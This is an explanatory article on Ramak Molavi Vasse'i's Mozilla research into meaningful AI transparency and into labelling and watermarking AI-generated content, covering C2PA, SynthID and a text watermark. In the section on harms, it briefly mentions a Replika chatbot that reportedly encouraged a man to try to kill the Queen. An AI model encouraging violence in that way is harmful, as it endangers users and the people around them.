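# Ramak Molavi Vasse'i's research on AI transparency at Mozilla

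## Molavi Vasse'i's role at Mozilla and the idea of meaningful transparency

Ramak Molavi Vasse'i is a German lawyer and researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). From September 2021 to April 2024 she led the Meaningful AI Transparency project at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. She studied what people need to know about the AI systems they use, or that others use on them, and how much of it they actually learn. The project produced two main reports. *AI Transparency in Practice* (2023), which she wrote with the data scientist Jesse McCrosky, covers what the people who build AI systems disclose about them. *In Transparency We Trust?* (2024), which she wrote with Gabriel Udoh, covers labelling and watermarking AI-generated content.

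### Her work and her title

On her website, The Law Technologist, Molavi Vasse'i describes herself as an independent AI researcher and digital rights campaigner. She is also a visiting lecturer at the University of Potsdam, advises on AI governance, and publishes on privacy, data protection and the regulation of new technologies.

At the Mozilla Foundation, she was part of Insights, a research team led by Kasia Odrozek. Mozilla lists eight team members and says the team does research and makes recommendations on trustworthy AI, mainly on transparency, data governance and equity.

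Some descriptions of Molavi Vasse'i call her a Mozilla senior fellow, but Mozilla's own pages give a different title. Her Mozilla author page, *Ramak Molavi Vasse'i*, lists her as "Senior Researcher, Mozilla Insights". She signed her early 2022 call for survey participants, *Mozilla research survey on AI Transparency Best Practices*, as "Senior Researcher, Algorithmic Transparency". Mozilla (2023) called her its "AI transparency research lead" in a press release about the first report, which describes the same job by its function.

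Senior fellow was a separate position. Mozilla recruited its first cohort of Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI in 2022, when Molavi Vasse'i was already working on her project, and gave each of the six up to two years to pursue a topic of their own. Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* page lists fifteen current and former fellows, and she is not among them. The page does not claim to list every former fellow, so her absence is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the titles on the other pages. The mistake may have arisen because two of the fellows, Amber Sinha and Bogdana Rakova, worked on AI transparency in the same years and helped with the 2023 report.

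### What meaningful transparency means

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky use "meaningful transparency" to mean information about an AI system that a particular group of people can understand and act on. They judge a disclosure by whether its recipient has the technical knowledge to follow it and whether it serves the recipient's purpose, such as finding out who is responsible, challenging a decision, or checking that the decision was fair. Whether a document is transparent therefore depends on who receives it. A long technical description might be transparent to an auditor but not to someone whose loan application a bank has turned down.

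Publishing more can therefore make things worse. People who receive more notices than they can process become tired and cynical, which Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky call transparency fatigue and compare to the effect of cookie banners on privacy. A long disclosure can also give people a false sense of control. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky cite research suggesting that people can trust an AI system just because they received a lot of information about it, and other research in which effective transparency made users more likely to second-guess a system's recommendations. Both findings could be true if the amount of information makes people trust a system, while information they can use makes them question it. In that case, a builder who wants users' trust has a reason to publish more information even if it isn't useful to them.

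Explainability is a narrower idea that means accounting for a model's outputs, such as why it rejected an applicant or flagged a scan. Many models are too complex for anyone to read directly, so engineers often use a second, simpler model to approximate them. LIME, a well-known tool of this kind, examines how the complex model behaves on inputs similar to a single case. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat explainability as one part of transparency, which also includes the system's purpose, the source of its data, its social and environmental effects, who is accountable for it, and its metric, the quantity its designers set it to maximise or predict. They give the example of pricing software that is advertised as a way to find the market price but really maximises profits for property owners. A tenant could receive a correct list of the factors behind one rent without learning that the software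 maximises owners' profits.

Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a decision and correct it if it was wrong. Transparency can help, since people cannot complain to a company they cannot identify. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky worry that transparency may become a substitute for accountability and shift the burden to the people whom the decision affects. They cite an analysis of explanation tools which found that people might wrongly hold patients responsible for an algorithm's results because they believe patients have some control over an algorithm that comes with explanations.

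A diagnostic system is a good test of the definition. Suppose a hospital uses software to look for cancer in scans, and the developers trained it on records from a few other hospitals. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky explain why the source of such records matters. If the records include only cases diagnosed at a hospital, communities that seek care less often will appear healthier than they are. A system trained on those records may miss disease in those communities.

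The doctor who uses the software needs to know which patients the records covered, how often the system misses a tumour in patients like the one they are seeing, and when to disregard it, so that they can order another test. The patient needs to know that software took part in the diagnosis, whether it works less well for people like them, who made the final decision, and how to get a second opinion. An auditor needs far more detail to check the developer's figures independently, including the origin of the data, the metric, the error rates for each group of patients, and the record of mistakes since the hospital started using the system. All three need to know about the missing patients, in different forms. An explanation of one scan, such as a picture highlighting the suspicious area, could be useful to the doctor, but none of the three would learn from it that patients were missing from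 the records.

The definition works fairly well here, but the case raises two difficulties. A patient can act on a warning only if the hospital offers a second opinion, which disclosure can't provide. Somebody also has to decide what patients need to know, and a developer who wants to disclose little could use their limited technical knowledge as a reason. On the second difficulty, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky say that builders should work out each group's needs with people from that group. For matters too complex for most people, they suggest delegation. Car buyers, for example, leave brake testing to regulators and standards bodies. In the same way, the auditor's file protects patients even though they will never read it.

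### Who answered the Mozilla survey

Mozilla uses "builder" to mean a person who designs, develops or manages an AI system. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky drew on an anonymous survey of 52 builders and interviews with seven others. The survey respondents were nine software engineers, nine machine learning engineers, nine data scientists, five developers and 20 people in other roles, such as product managers, designers and internal auditors. Most were building systems for government, public services, health care or finance.

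To find people who already worked on AI transparency, Molavi Vasse'i and colleagues searched LinkedIn, Twitter, GitHub and Slack channels for people who described themselves that way, asked contacts in AI ethics for names, and approached startups that sell transparency services. Molavi Vasse'i also posted the call for participants on the European AI Alliance, an online forum of the European Commission, and told a commenter there that the survey was aimed at a niche audience. Only nine participants gave a location. *Mozilla Study Reveals AI Transparency is Rarely Prioritized Among Tech Builders*, the press release as published by McCrosky's employer, Thoughtworks, lists the seven countries: India, England, Scotland, Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Cyprus.

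The survey, described in the call as taking about 15 minutes, had 48 questions. Only 19 of the 52 participants finished it, so most of the later findings rest on fewer than 20 answers. The published results also list 55 respondents for one question about data, three more than the survey had.

The deadline for the call was 18 February 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release. The report discusses general-purpose chatbots, but the answers come mainly from people who built systems for more specific tasks, such as forecasting or text processing.

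### What builders put first

Forty-eight participants ranked twelve possible motives for working on transparency. According to Mozilla, "accuracy and target goal achievement" came first, meaning that builders wanted to see inside their systems mainly to debug and improve them. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky name legal compliance and audits as the motives that participants cited least. Mozilla's press release adds that over 90% of respondents ranked ethical guidelines 11th out of twelve. That many people are unlikely to have chosen the same place independently, so ethical guidelines probably finished 11th overall. The press release also slightly overstates the result by presenting a ranking of motives for transparency work as evidence of what motivates people when they design and deploy AI in general.

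The interviews help explain the order. One builder said that management put business first and would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Staff could discuss ethics as long as the discussions did not lead to decisions that hurt the business. Of the 52 survey participants, 31 had a veto over decisions about AI and 21 could only advise.

Other answers suggest that builders paid more attention to the law where it was specific. Participants complained of a lack of regulation. The EU's AI Act was still a draft, and although data protection and anti-discrimination laws already applied to AI, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky suspected that weak enforcement and the absence of common standards had limited their effect. Fourteen of 16 respondents said that their organisation assessed the privacy implications of its AI models. About seven of 15 had carried out any internal assessment of effects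 on individuals and society, and five of 15 looked at environmental effects. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky connect the high figure for privacy with the well-defined data protection rules that several countries have, though the number of respondents is tiny.

Builders also had doubts about their own metrics. Of 24 who answered, 92% said they understood what their system was optimising, but only 68% of 25 respondents thought that metric matched the system's stated goal. One participant reported a metric that took no account of vulnerable groups. These findings bear on the definition of meaningful transparency, because a builder who cannot say whether a system serves its stated purpose cannot tell a patient or a customer either.

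### Trust in explanation tools

Nineteen participants said how far they trusted the explanations their tools produced. None trusted them fully. Twelve (63%) distrusted them outright, and the other seven were sceptical or unsure.

Their reasons were mostly practical. Tools sometimes gave misleading or wrong explanations. An explanation simpler than the model it describes must also omit something, and the user may not know what. Several participants found the tools hard to use or their output hard to understand. Builders added that domain experts, the doctors and bankers who receive the explanations, often do not admit when they don't understand one, so the developers never learn that it failed. One participant was uncomfortable accepting tools from large technology companies.

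Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky concluded that it would be premature to recommend a particular tool. When someone must be able to trace a decision, they advise builders to choose an interpretable model, one that a human expert can inspect directly, over a complex model with explanations added afterwards. They rely on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who showed that a very small set of rules predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts. The argument is good when the inputs are a short list of facts such as age and previous convictions, but it applies less easily to scans, speech or free text, where the inputs have no such natural meaning. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky accept that the complex model performs much better in some cases.

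Others have noticed the same gap between research and practice. *Making Transparency Advocates* (2024) describes a workshop that trains professionals to push for transparency inside their own organisations. Its premise is that organisations have still not fully adopted explanation methods after a decade of research on them.

### What builders disclosed and what they recommended

Participants described disclosing a fair amount to paying clients and expert users, who received reports on past decisions, breakdowns of a decision by factor, descriptions of the data, and model cards (short summaries of what a model does). The survey received only one answer about transparency for people affected by a decision, which was that such people generally cannot debug a system. None of the 26 participants in that part of the survey described any current way of informing regulators, journalists or campaign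 groups, and none was working on information for the general public.

Even for clients, participants' practices differed from their recommendations. They ranked dashboards high among the things clients should have, but none of their organisations offered one. They ranked model cards lowest but often used them. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky suggest that model cards remain in use because they are familiar and take little effort to write.

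Part of this gap could reflect who kept answering the survey. Questions about current practice came early, when 26 to 28 people were still responding, while questions about what builders recommended came near the end and drew answers from between four and 19. The more important result is the near absence of disclosure to people outside the client relationship, which does not depend on this comparison.

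Some builders defended disclosing less. Those who worked on fraud and malware detection pointed out that explaining how a system catches offenders also helps offenders avoid it, and others worried about exposing trade secrets. One participant argued that meaningful transparency for affected people is impossible, because nobody will have the resources to process the information once every service uses AI and provides it. This is a serious objection to the whole idea, and delegation answers only part of it. A regulator can check a system's error rates on everyone's behalf, but it can't decide for a patient whether to contest a diagnosis.

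Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also asked the builders about their central problem, the right way and the right degree to deliver transparency to different groups. Half of the participants left the question blank. Interviewees called it a very good question, but none gave a concrete answer. At this point, the project had a definition of meaningful transparency but no tested method for producing it.

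### How far the findings reach

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky call the research exploratory and state that it cannot represent builders in general. The sample is too small for that. Even if the 19 people who answered the question on trust had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of builders who distrust explanation tools would run from roughly 41% to 81%. Up to about 15% of builders could trust the tools fully without any of them appearing among the 19.

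The sample was also not random, and the direction of the resulting error is fairly clear for some findings. People who work on transparency, most of them for 20% to 50% of their time, probably care about it more than other builders do. Even they report little support from management and almost no disclosure to the public, so the situation elsewhere is unlikely to be better. The direction is unclear for trust in tools. Specialists know the flaws of their tools best, which could lower their trust, but some participants may have come from companies that sell the tools, which could raise it. The survey is good evidence that these obstacles exist and of how practitioners describe them, but its percentages should not be generalized beyond the participants.

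*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Each of its 100 criteria covers whether a company has disclosed a particular item. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the models' effects.

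Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers changed the criteria for 2025 and made several stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the set of companies changed too. But some of the decline is real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

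The Index covers mostly very large companies, while the Mozilla survey covered individuals in many sectors, so their results cannot be combined to show a trend. Their findings do agree on who gets informed. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than those serving consumers, and the top three scorers all sell to businesses. The builders in Molavi Vasse'i's survey had likewise reserved their disclosures for clients. The Index is also lenient by her definition, because a company can score a point for publishing a fact whether or not the people its model affects can understand or use it.

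## How AI-generated content can be labelled or marked

A year after the builder study, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh took up the narrower transparency question of how people can find out that a picture, recording or text came from AI. Their *In Transparency We Trust?* (2024) reviews existing papers, platform rules and laws, but does not test any of the methods it covers. It uses "disclosure" for any means of making it known that content is synthetic, meaning that AI generated or heavily altered it.

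### The spectrum of syntheticity

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe four stages of content, arguing that it does not divide neatly into human and synthetic. Raw content is a photo straight from the camera or a text that someone wrote unaided. Minimally processed content has had light editing, such as a contrast adjustment or a grammar check. Ultra-processed content is content that software has altered more heavily, such as a photo with a replaced face or a text with whole paragraphs rewritten by the paraphrasing tool Quillbot. Fully synthetic content is AI-generated from the start.

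The names come from food. Pasteurisation makes milk safer and a video filter can make a scene clearer, but heavy processing can remove what made the original valuable. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh warn of harm only from the last two stages, and mainly where people expect facts. Audiences for games and films usually know what they see is invented.

The spectrum measures how much software changed, which is a poor guide to how far the audience is misled. A colour-corrected photograph is minimally processed, and hardly anyone would want a warning on it. But if the photograph is evidence of an assault and the editor has deepened the red of a bruise, the small change matters a great deal. Face swaps and essays reworded with Quillbot are at the same stage of the spectrum, but they can mislead people to very different degrees. A face swap may leave most of a real photograph untouched and still put a person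 somewhere they never were. Quillbot may alter nearly every sentence of an essay while the argument remains the student's own, which misleads a teacher who is grading the prose but matters very little to a reader who only wants the argument.

It would be better to require disclosure where AI has changed something the audience relies on, such as who was present, what happened, or who wrote a graded text. That rule would cover most face swaps outside obvious fiction, few colour corrections, and paraphrased essays only where authorship matters. But someone has to judge the context, which a platform handling millions of uploads can't do well. A rule that every output of a generative model must be marked is much easier to apply, but it places the same requirement on a birthday card as on a forged speech.

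The two rules could work together. Hidden marks can start low on the spectrum because they take none of the audience's attention. It makes sense to save visible labels for changes that matter, since they take attention and can add to transparency fatigue. However, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh warn that using hidden marks to log every step of an edit amounts to surveillance of the creator and could expose people who make political material in confidence.

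### Labels that people can perceive

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh divide disclosure into human-facing and machine-readable methods. People can see, hear or read human-facing disclosure without a tool. Machine-readable disclosure uses marks that people do not notice and that require software to read. The researchers separate the two because human-facing disclosure serves public awareness, while machine-readable disclosure helps track and manage files. A logo stamped across a picture counts as a visual label because people can see it, though many would call it a watermark. The researchers rate human-facing methods "low" and machine-readable methods "fair" at reducing harm.

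Visual labels are icons or short texts on or beside the content. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has a standard icon for AI-generated posts. Anyone who can see the icon and knows what it means can use it. But people can remove a label with simple editing tools, and a dishonest creator can leave it off. Someone could also discredit a genuine photograph by falsely labelling it "AI-generated". Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh cite a study in the United States, China, Mexico, Brazil and India in which people associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Those words would be a bad choice for a label meant only to show how something was made.

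Audio labels are spoken notices or recognisable sounds. They suit phone calls, where a voice can say "I am a chatbot" before the conversation starts. In a podcast or a song, they interrupt the listener, who may mistake them for part of the recording. People who join late miss a notice at the beginning, deaf people cannot hear it, and an editor can cut it out. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh found little research on audible labels compared with inaudible marks.

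Written descriptions include captions, bylines, profile notes and text screens before or during a video. They can give details such as which scenes are synthetic, where the material came from and whether the people shown agreed. Some readers will find a detailed description too long or too technical, and viewers who stop early will miss a notice at the end. A caption on a platform's page isn't included when someone downloads the video. The web edition of the report mistakenly repeats its table on audio labels under written descriptions, but the PDF by Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh has the correct table.

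### Marks that software reads

Metadata marking stores information about the content in the same file, such as the creator, the time, the editing software and a note that AI was involved. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh call this "metadata watermarking", although engineers usually keep "watermark" for a signal inside the content itself. Many ordinary programs can read metadata, but many can also change it, and platforms often discard it when a user uploads a file.

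Frequency marking embeds a mark in the image or sound itself. An image is a sum of patterns, from broad shifts in brightness to fine texture, and a sound is a sum of low and high tones. Software separates these components, slightly strengthens or weakens some, and recombines them. Each adjustment is spread over many pixels or moments, so people don't notice it, but a program that looks for the right adjustments can find them. Heavy alteration of the file can damage a weak mark, but a mark that is too strong becomes visible or audible.

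In cryptographic marking, as Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe it, only the holder of a key can detect, remove or change the mark. This depends on the key being kept safe and the method having no flaws. They consider it strong for images, audio and video but weak for text, because copying and pasting text drops the formatting and metadata that hold the mark.

Statistical marking spreads a pattern across many small choices, such as the choices between words in a text. No single choice reveals the pattern, so a detector needs a passage long enough to distinguish it from chance, and usually a key as well.

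These four categories overlap because they are based on different properties. "Metadata" and "frequency" describe where the mark is, "statistical" describes how a detector finds it, and "cryptographic" describes who can create or check it, so a single system can fit several categories. The statistical watermark for text that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh use as their example depends on a cryptographic key, and it survives copying and pasting because it lies in the choice of words. It is easier to classify a system by whether its mark is in the content or beside it, and whether a key protects it.

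### What C2PA and SynthID actually do

The confusion is greatest in the report's examples of cryptographic watermarking. One is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh say that the standard inserts a watermark into content that lets people check its origin. In C2PA's current specification, a watermark is optional, and the central element is a signed record called a manifest, which is normally embedded in the file as provenance metadata.

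When an AI tool uses the C2PA standard to label a picture it has produced, it writes a record, called a manifest, stating that it created the picture. The manifest may also list the user's prompt as an input. The tool computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if any of the hashed data changes, and signs the manifest with a digital certificate. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered the picture without updating the manifest, the hashes no longer match. C2PA calls this link between manifest and file a hard binding and requires one in every standard manifest.

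Hard bindings are good at exposing tampering but cannot restore a lost manifest. C2PA (2025) acknowledged that social media platforms often resize pictures and drop the manifest in the process. The optional watermark carries an identifier that software can then use to look up a stored copy. Software can also find the copy using a fingerprint computed from the picture's features. This method doesn't change the picture, but near-matches are possible, and C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

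A valid manifest shows that a recognised signer made certain statements about a file and that nobody has tampered with them since. According to C2PA, it does not establish that those statements are true. A manifest is still more useful than a yes-or-no label for placing content on the spectrum of syntheticity, because it can list each edit and source image. A face swap could appear as a real photograph plus an added component, if the editing software recorded it accurately.

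*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, works. After an image model finishes a picture, a neural network called an encoder makes slight changes to it, which a second network, the decoder, has learned to recognise. Google adds this mark to all its AI-generated images without the user doing anything. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe SynthID differently, as encrypting and decrypting watermarks, and say that users can easily add digital signatures to their own AI-generated photos, but the method in *SynthID-Image* does not resemble a digital signature.

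SynthID's encoder adds a watermark to finished pictures, so it can work with any image model. Its designers must balance picture quality, robustness to everyday changes such as compression, and the amount of information the mark carries. A visible mark could be very robust and carry a lot of information. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wrote that cryptographic watermarks can be nearly impossible to erase without damaging the content. Gowal and colleagues are more cautious, despite their interest in presenting SynthID well. They call perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. These attacks include removing the mark from a synthetic image and forging it on a real photograph.

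### A text watermark worked through

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed the report's example of statistical marking while on leave at OpenAI. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. Aaronson's scheme replaces this random choice with one that only looks random, as he explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the 2022 talk that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh cite.

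The scheme uses a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret key and a short run of tokens into a number r between 0 and 1. Anyone with the key can recompute r, but it looks random to everyone else. The lecture covers only the case where several tokens are equally likely. Aaronson gave the general rule in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, which is to choose the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token.

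Suppose the text so far is "We spent the afternoon at the", and the model allows two continuations.

| Next token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 0.7 | 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| lake | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 0.48 |

The software writes "lake", although the model gave it a lower probability than "beach". This does not distort the text in the long run, because r takes different values after different words. The software picks "lake" whenever the r of "beach" is smaller than the r of "lake" raised to the power 7/3. If both numbers are uniformly random, the chance of that is the average of r^(7/3) between 0 and 1, which is 1/(7/3 + 1), or 0.3. A reader without the key therefore sees "lake" as often as the model's probabilities predict.

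To check a text later, the holder of the key recomputes r for every run of tokens (Aaronson was using runs of five) and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). "Lake" adds ln 5, or about 1.61, while "beach" would have added about 0.69. In unmarked text, r is spread evenly and the average contribution is 1. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high r, and the average for a choice between 0.7 and 0.3 is about 1.45. Over a hundred such choices, unmarked text would total around 100, usually within about 10 either way, and marked text around 145. Detection requires neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities.

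Real text gives the model less freedom to choose its words. Aaronson said the model was more than 99% sure that "hill" would follow "The ball rolls down the", which leaves almost no room for a mark. A list of prime numbers leaves practically none. He proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the mark grows with log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length of text required, while reducing the acceptable error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. In tests of a prototype, a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.

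The watermark survives small edits and reordered paragraphs because most runs of tokens stay intact, but thorough rewording or translation destroys it. Detecting it requires a key. If the key were published, any teacher could check an essay, but a cheat could also keep editing until the mark disappeared, and someone could put OpenAI's mark on words its model never wrote. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe the general idea correctly, but their description of statistical watermarks as "robust, secure and reliable" is accurate only for light edits.

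### Reading a mark and guessing from the content

Watermark detectors like Aaronson's look for a mark that somebody added, while classifiers examine unmarked content and estimate, from features such as style, whether AI made it. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh discuss both under the detection of machine-readable marks, but their main evidence that detection is unreliable comes from classifiers. They cite a study in which classifiers wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than others, which is plausible for software that relies on style. There is no obvious reason for a detector like Aaronson's to share that bias, because its numbers depend on the key, not on how fluent the writing is.

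Their other example is a classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023 and withdrew later that year because of its low accuracy. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!*, the tool flagged 26% of the AI-written texts in a test set and 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if a university checked 1,000 essays and AI had written 100 of them, the classifier would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the 900 human-written ones. Humans would have written about three in four of the flagged essays. A clean result would also mean little, because 74 of the 893 unflagged essays, or 8%, would still be AI-written, compared with 10% before the check.

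The result depends heavily on how common AI writing is. If AI had written half the essays, the classifier would flag 130 correctly and 45 wrongly. OpenAI also measured its rates on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, so everyday performance could have differed. These figures cover one early tool and don't measure how well watermark detectors work. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, compare image watermarks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, 900 unmarked images would produce about one false alarm.

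Classifiers still have the advantage of not needing the cooperation of whoever made the content. But Aaronson told AXRP that a language model's purpose is to write what a human would write, so text from better models should be harder to tell apart from human writing. In 2025, Gowal and colleagues considered classifiers generally less reliable than watermarks. They added that even a perfect classifier would usually not reveal which system made a picture, or how.

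### Marking and detection in 2026

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wrote that suitable detection mechanisms were often missing. That has changed considerably for images, video and audio. By 19 May 2026, Google had put SynthID marks on more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the checking tool in its Gemini app 50 million times, according to the trade site PPC Land. The same month, Quartz (2026) reported that Google was bringing these checks to its search engine and the Chrome browser. Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google had also widened its support for C2PA's records. A user may therefore get evidence about a picture from both a mark in its pixels and a signed history that accompanies it.

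It is easy to misread "no SynthID mark found" as meaning that a human made the content, and an app that presents the result that way would mislead people. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, pointed out that Google's detector finds SynthID marks and cannot recognise AI-generated content in general, so it would miss ChatGPT's output, for example. That gap may be narrowing, since *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) named OpenAI, Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA among the companies Google was working with.

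Marking is less advanced for text than for other media. Aaronson wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk from October 2025, that OpenAI never deployed his scheme, partly because it feared that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor. Google uses a very similar method, also called SynthID, for text from Gemini, but at that time people had to apply for access to the detector and Google rarely granted it. The detector was of little use to Aaronson's colleagues, who kept asking him for a way to check students' essays. The checks that Quartz described for Search cover images, video and audio.

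Models that people can download and run themselves are harder to watermark. SynthID's image encoder and Aaronson's rule both work outside the model, so someone who controls the software can leave them out. Aaronson told AXRP in 2023 that it was an open question whether developers could build a watermark into a public model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that couldn't be removed without retraining the model from scratch.

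## Whether disclosure reduces harm

Requiring a mark that remains after editing and that anyone can check is worthwhile only if it prevents harm. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh attribute seven groups of harm to undisclosed synthetic content: lost trust in the media, harassment (including sexual deepfakes), identity theft and fraud, election interference, emotional manipulation, damage to AI models trained on other models' output, and lost income for artists and writers.

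Disclosure is a poor remedy for several of these harms. One example of emotional manipulation in the report is a man whom a Replika chatbot reportedly encouraged to try to kill the Queen, but Replika users know they are talking to software. An illustrator can lose work to a competitor who openly sells AI-generated pictures. A label would hardly have helped the more than 20 girls in Spain, the youngest aged eleven, who received explicit AI-generated pictures of themselves in September 2023. Hidden marks, however, could help prevent damage to AI models, because developers could use them to filter synthetic material out of training data.

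### The fitness check

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh borrowed the term "fitness check" from the European Commission for their own judgement of how well disclosure would reduce these harms. They started from six criteria that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses to evaluate public policies:

- Relevance: does the measure address the right problem?
- Coherence: does it fit with other measures?
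- Effectiveness: does it achieve its aims?
- Efficiency: does it use resources well?
- Impact: what else does it change, for better or worse?
- Sustainability: will the benefits last?

They used mainly effectiveness and, to a lesser extent, sustainability. They rated human-facing disclosure "low" and machine-readable disclosure "fair", for reasons that come down to five premises:

1. Bad actors will not label their content.
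2. People can easily remove labels.
3. A label works only if readers notice and understand it.
4. Some content does its harm as soon as someone sees it.
5. Hidden marks help only where a reliable detector is available.

### Three test cases

These premises matter to different degrees for a non-consensual sexual deepfake, a fake video of a candidate just before an election, and an honest advertiser's AI-generated picture.

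Someone who fakes a candidate's confession will not label it, and neither will most people who make sexual deepfakes to humiliate someone. An advertiser probably will if the rules require it. But platforms can also add visible labels without the creator's help. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Creators had added only about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had applied them. Visible labels are therefore still worth pursuing, though bad actors are a reason not to rely on creators to add them. Hidden marks have an advantage here because companies such as Google add them automatically, but a determined faker can run a model that adds none.

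Both kinds of disclosure can be removed. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh mention a fake picture of Donald Trump that his son reposted without the original note saying it was synthetic. Metadata is at least as fragile. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms stripped most of the original AI signals from uploaded files, although marks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read survived. Watermarks in the pixels can also be removed. The computer scientist Soheil Feizi, whose team had stripped most watermarks from a set of AI-generated images with simple techniques, warned in the Washington Examiner's *Digital detection tools struggle to identify AI-generated content, Mozilla analysis finds* that attackers could also add false marks to real images. A campaign could do this to discredit a genuine photograph of its candidate.

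A label on a candidate's video helps voters only if they notice, understand and believe it. A hidden mark has the same problem, because someone still has to tell voters what the detector found. Molavi Vasse'i acknowledged this in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla research reveals AI-generated content labeling falls short* (2024). She asked whether a platform that discovers a deepfake should flag it, which would bring back the drawbacks of labels, or block it, which would require someone to decide what to block. A label matters much less on an advertiser's picture of a sunset, because a customer who misses it loses nothing unless AI has also improved the look of the product.

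Harm on first sight matters most for sexual deepfakes, which humiliate their subjects even if every viewer knows the images are fake. A platform could use a hidden mark to catch such an image before anyone sees it, but the reason to block it is that it is sexual and non-consensual, not that AI made it. A platform that blocked everything with a mark would also stop the advertiser's picture and let through deepfakes from models that add no mark.

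Needing a detector is a drawback only of hidden marks. Detectors are much easier to find than they were in 2024, but platforms do not use them consistently. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 59 uploads to the four platforms, using 17 images and videos from ten AI tools. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals, and the researchers did nothing to hide them. The platforms labelled 36 of the uploads (61%). TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, and neither TikTok nor X labelled a picture from Adobe's image generator, which an honest advertiser might well use. Labels were rarer on posts already in circulation. Of 43 deepfakes the researchers found by searching for subjects such as war, migrants and politicians, only 14 (33%) had a label. A sexual deepfake sent in a private chat may never pass through a detector.

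Hidden marks have two advantages over labels. AI companies can add them without the user's cooperation, and marks in the content itself are harder to remove. With either method, people may not understand the disclosure, and the content may harm them as soon as they see it, unless a platform uses the hidden marks to block the content.

### The method behind the ratings

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh based their fitness check on desk research alone and called it "purely subjective". They did not state what would have earned a "good" rating, so another researcher could not repeat the check and expect the same result.

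They judged the two kinds of disclosure under partly different headings. For human-facing disclosure, they considered effectiveness, sustainability and the new problems that labels could create. For machine-readable disclosure, they considered effectiveness, the danger of relying on technology alone, and the benefits of combining measures. They left out sustainability there, although two of their sustainability arguments against labels apply equally to watermarks: the technology keeps changing, and a mark that means "AI" becomes less informative as more content is synthetic.

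They also treated public distrust as a drawback of labels only, but hidden marks can cause it too. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes a public backlash against text watermarking, in which critics said it would inevitably make AI-generated code worse. The paper calls the result "a verification problem that the public experiences as a trust problem".

The OECD criteria that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh set aside could have changed the outcome. Checking relevance would have separated the harms that come from non-disclosure from those that don't. Checking efficiency would have favoured visual labels, which they describe as cheaper than other methods.

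### Experiments on AI labels

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 provide a better test of whether labels work. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. In the first of their two experiments, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, there would be about a 54% chance that a random person who saw the label believed the claim less than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. In the second experiment, a label that also warned that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain label had no clear effect on whether people intended to share the post in either experiment.

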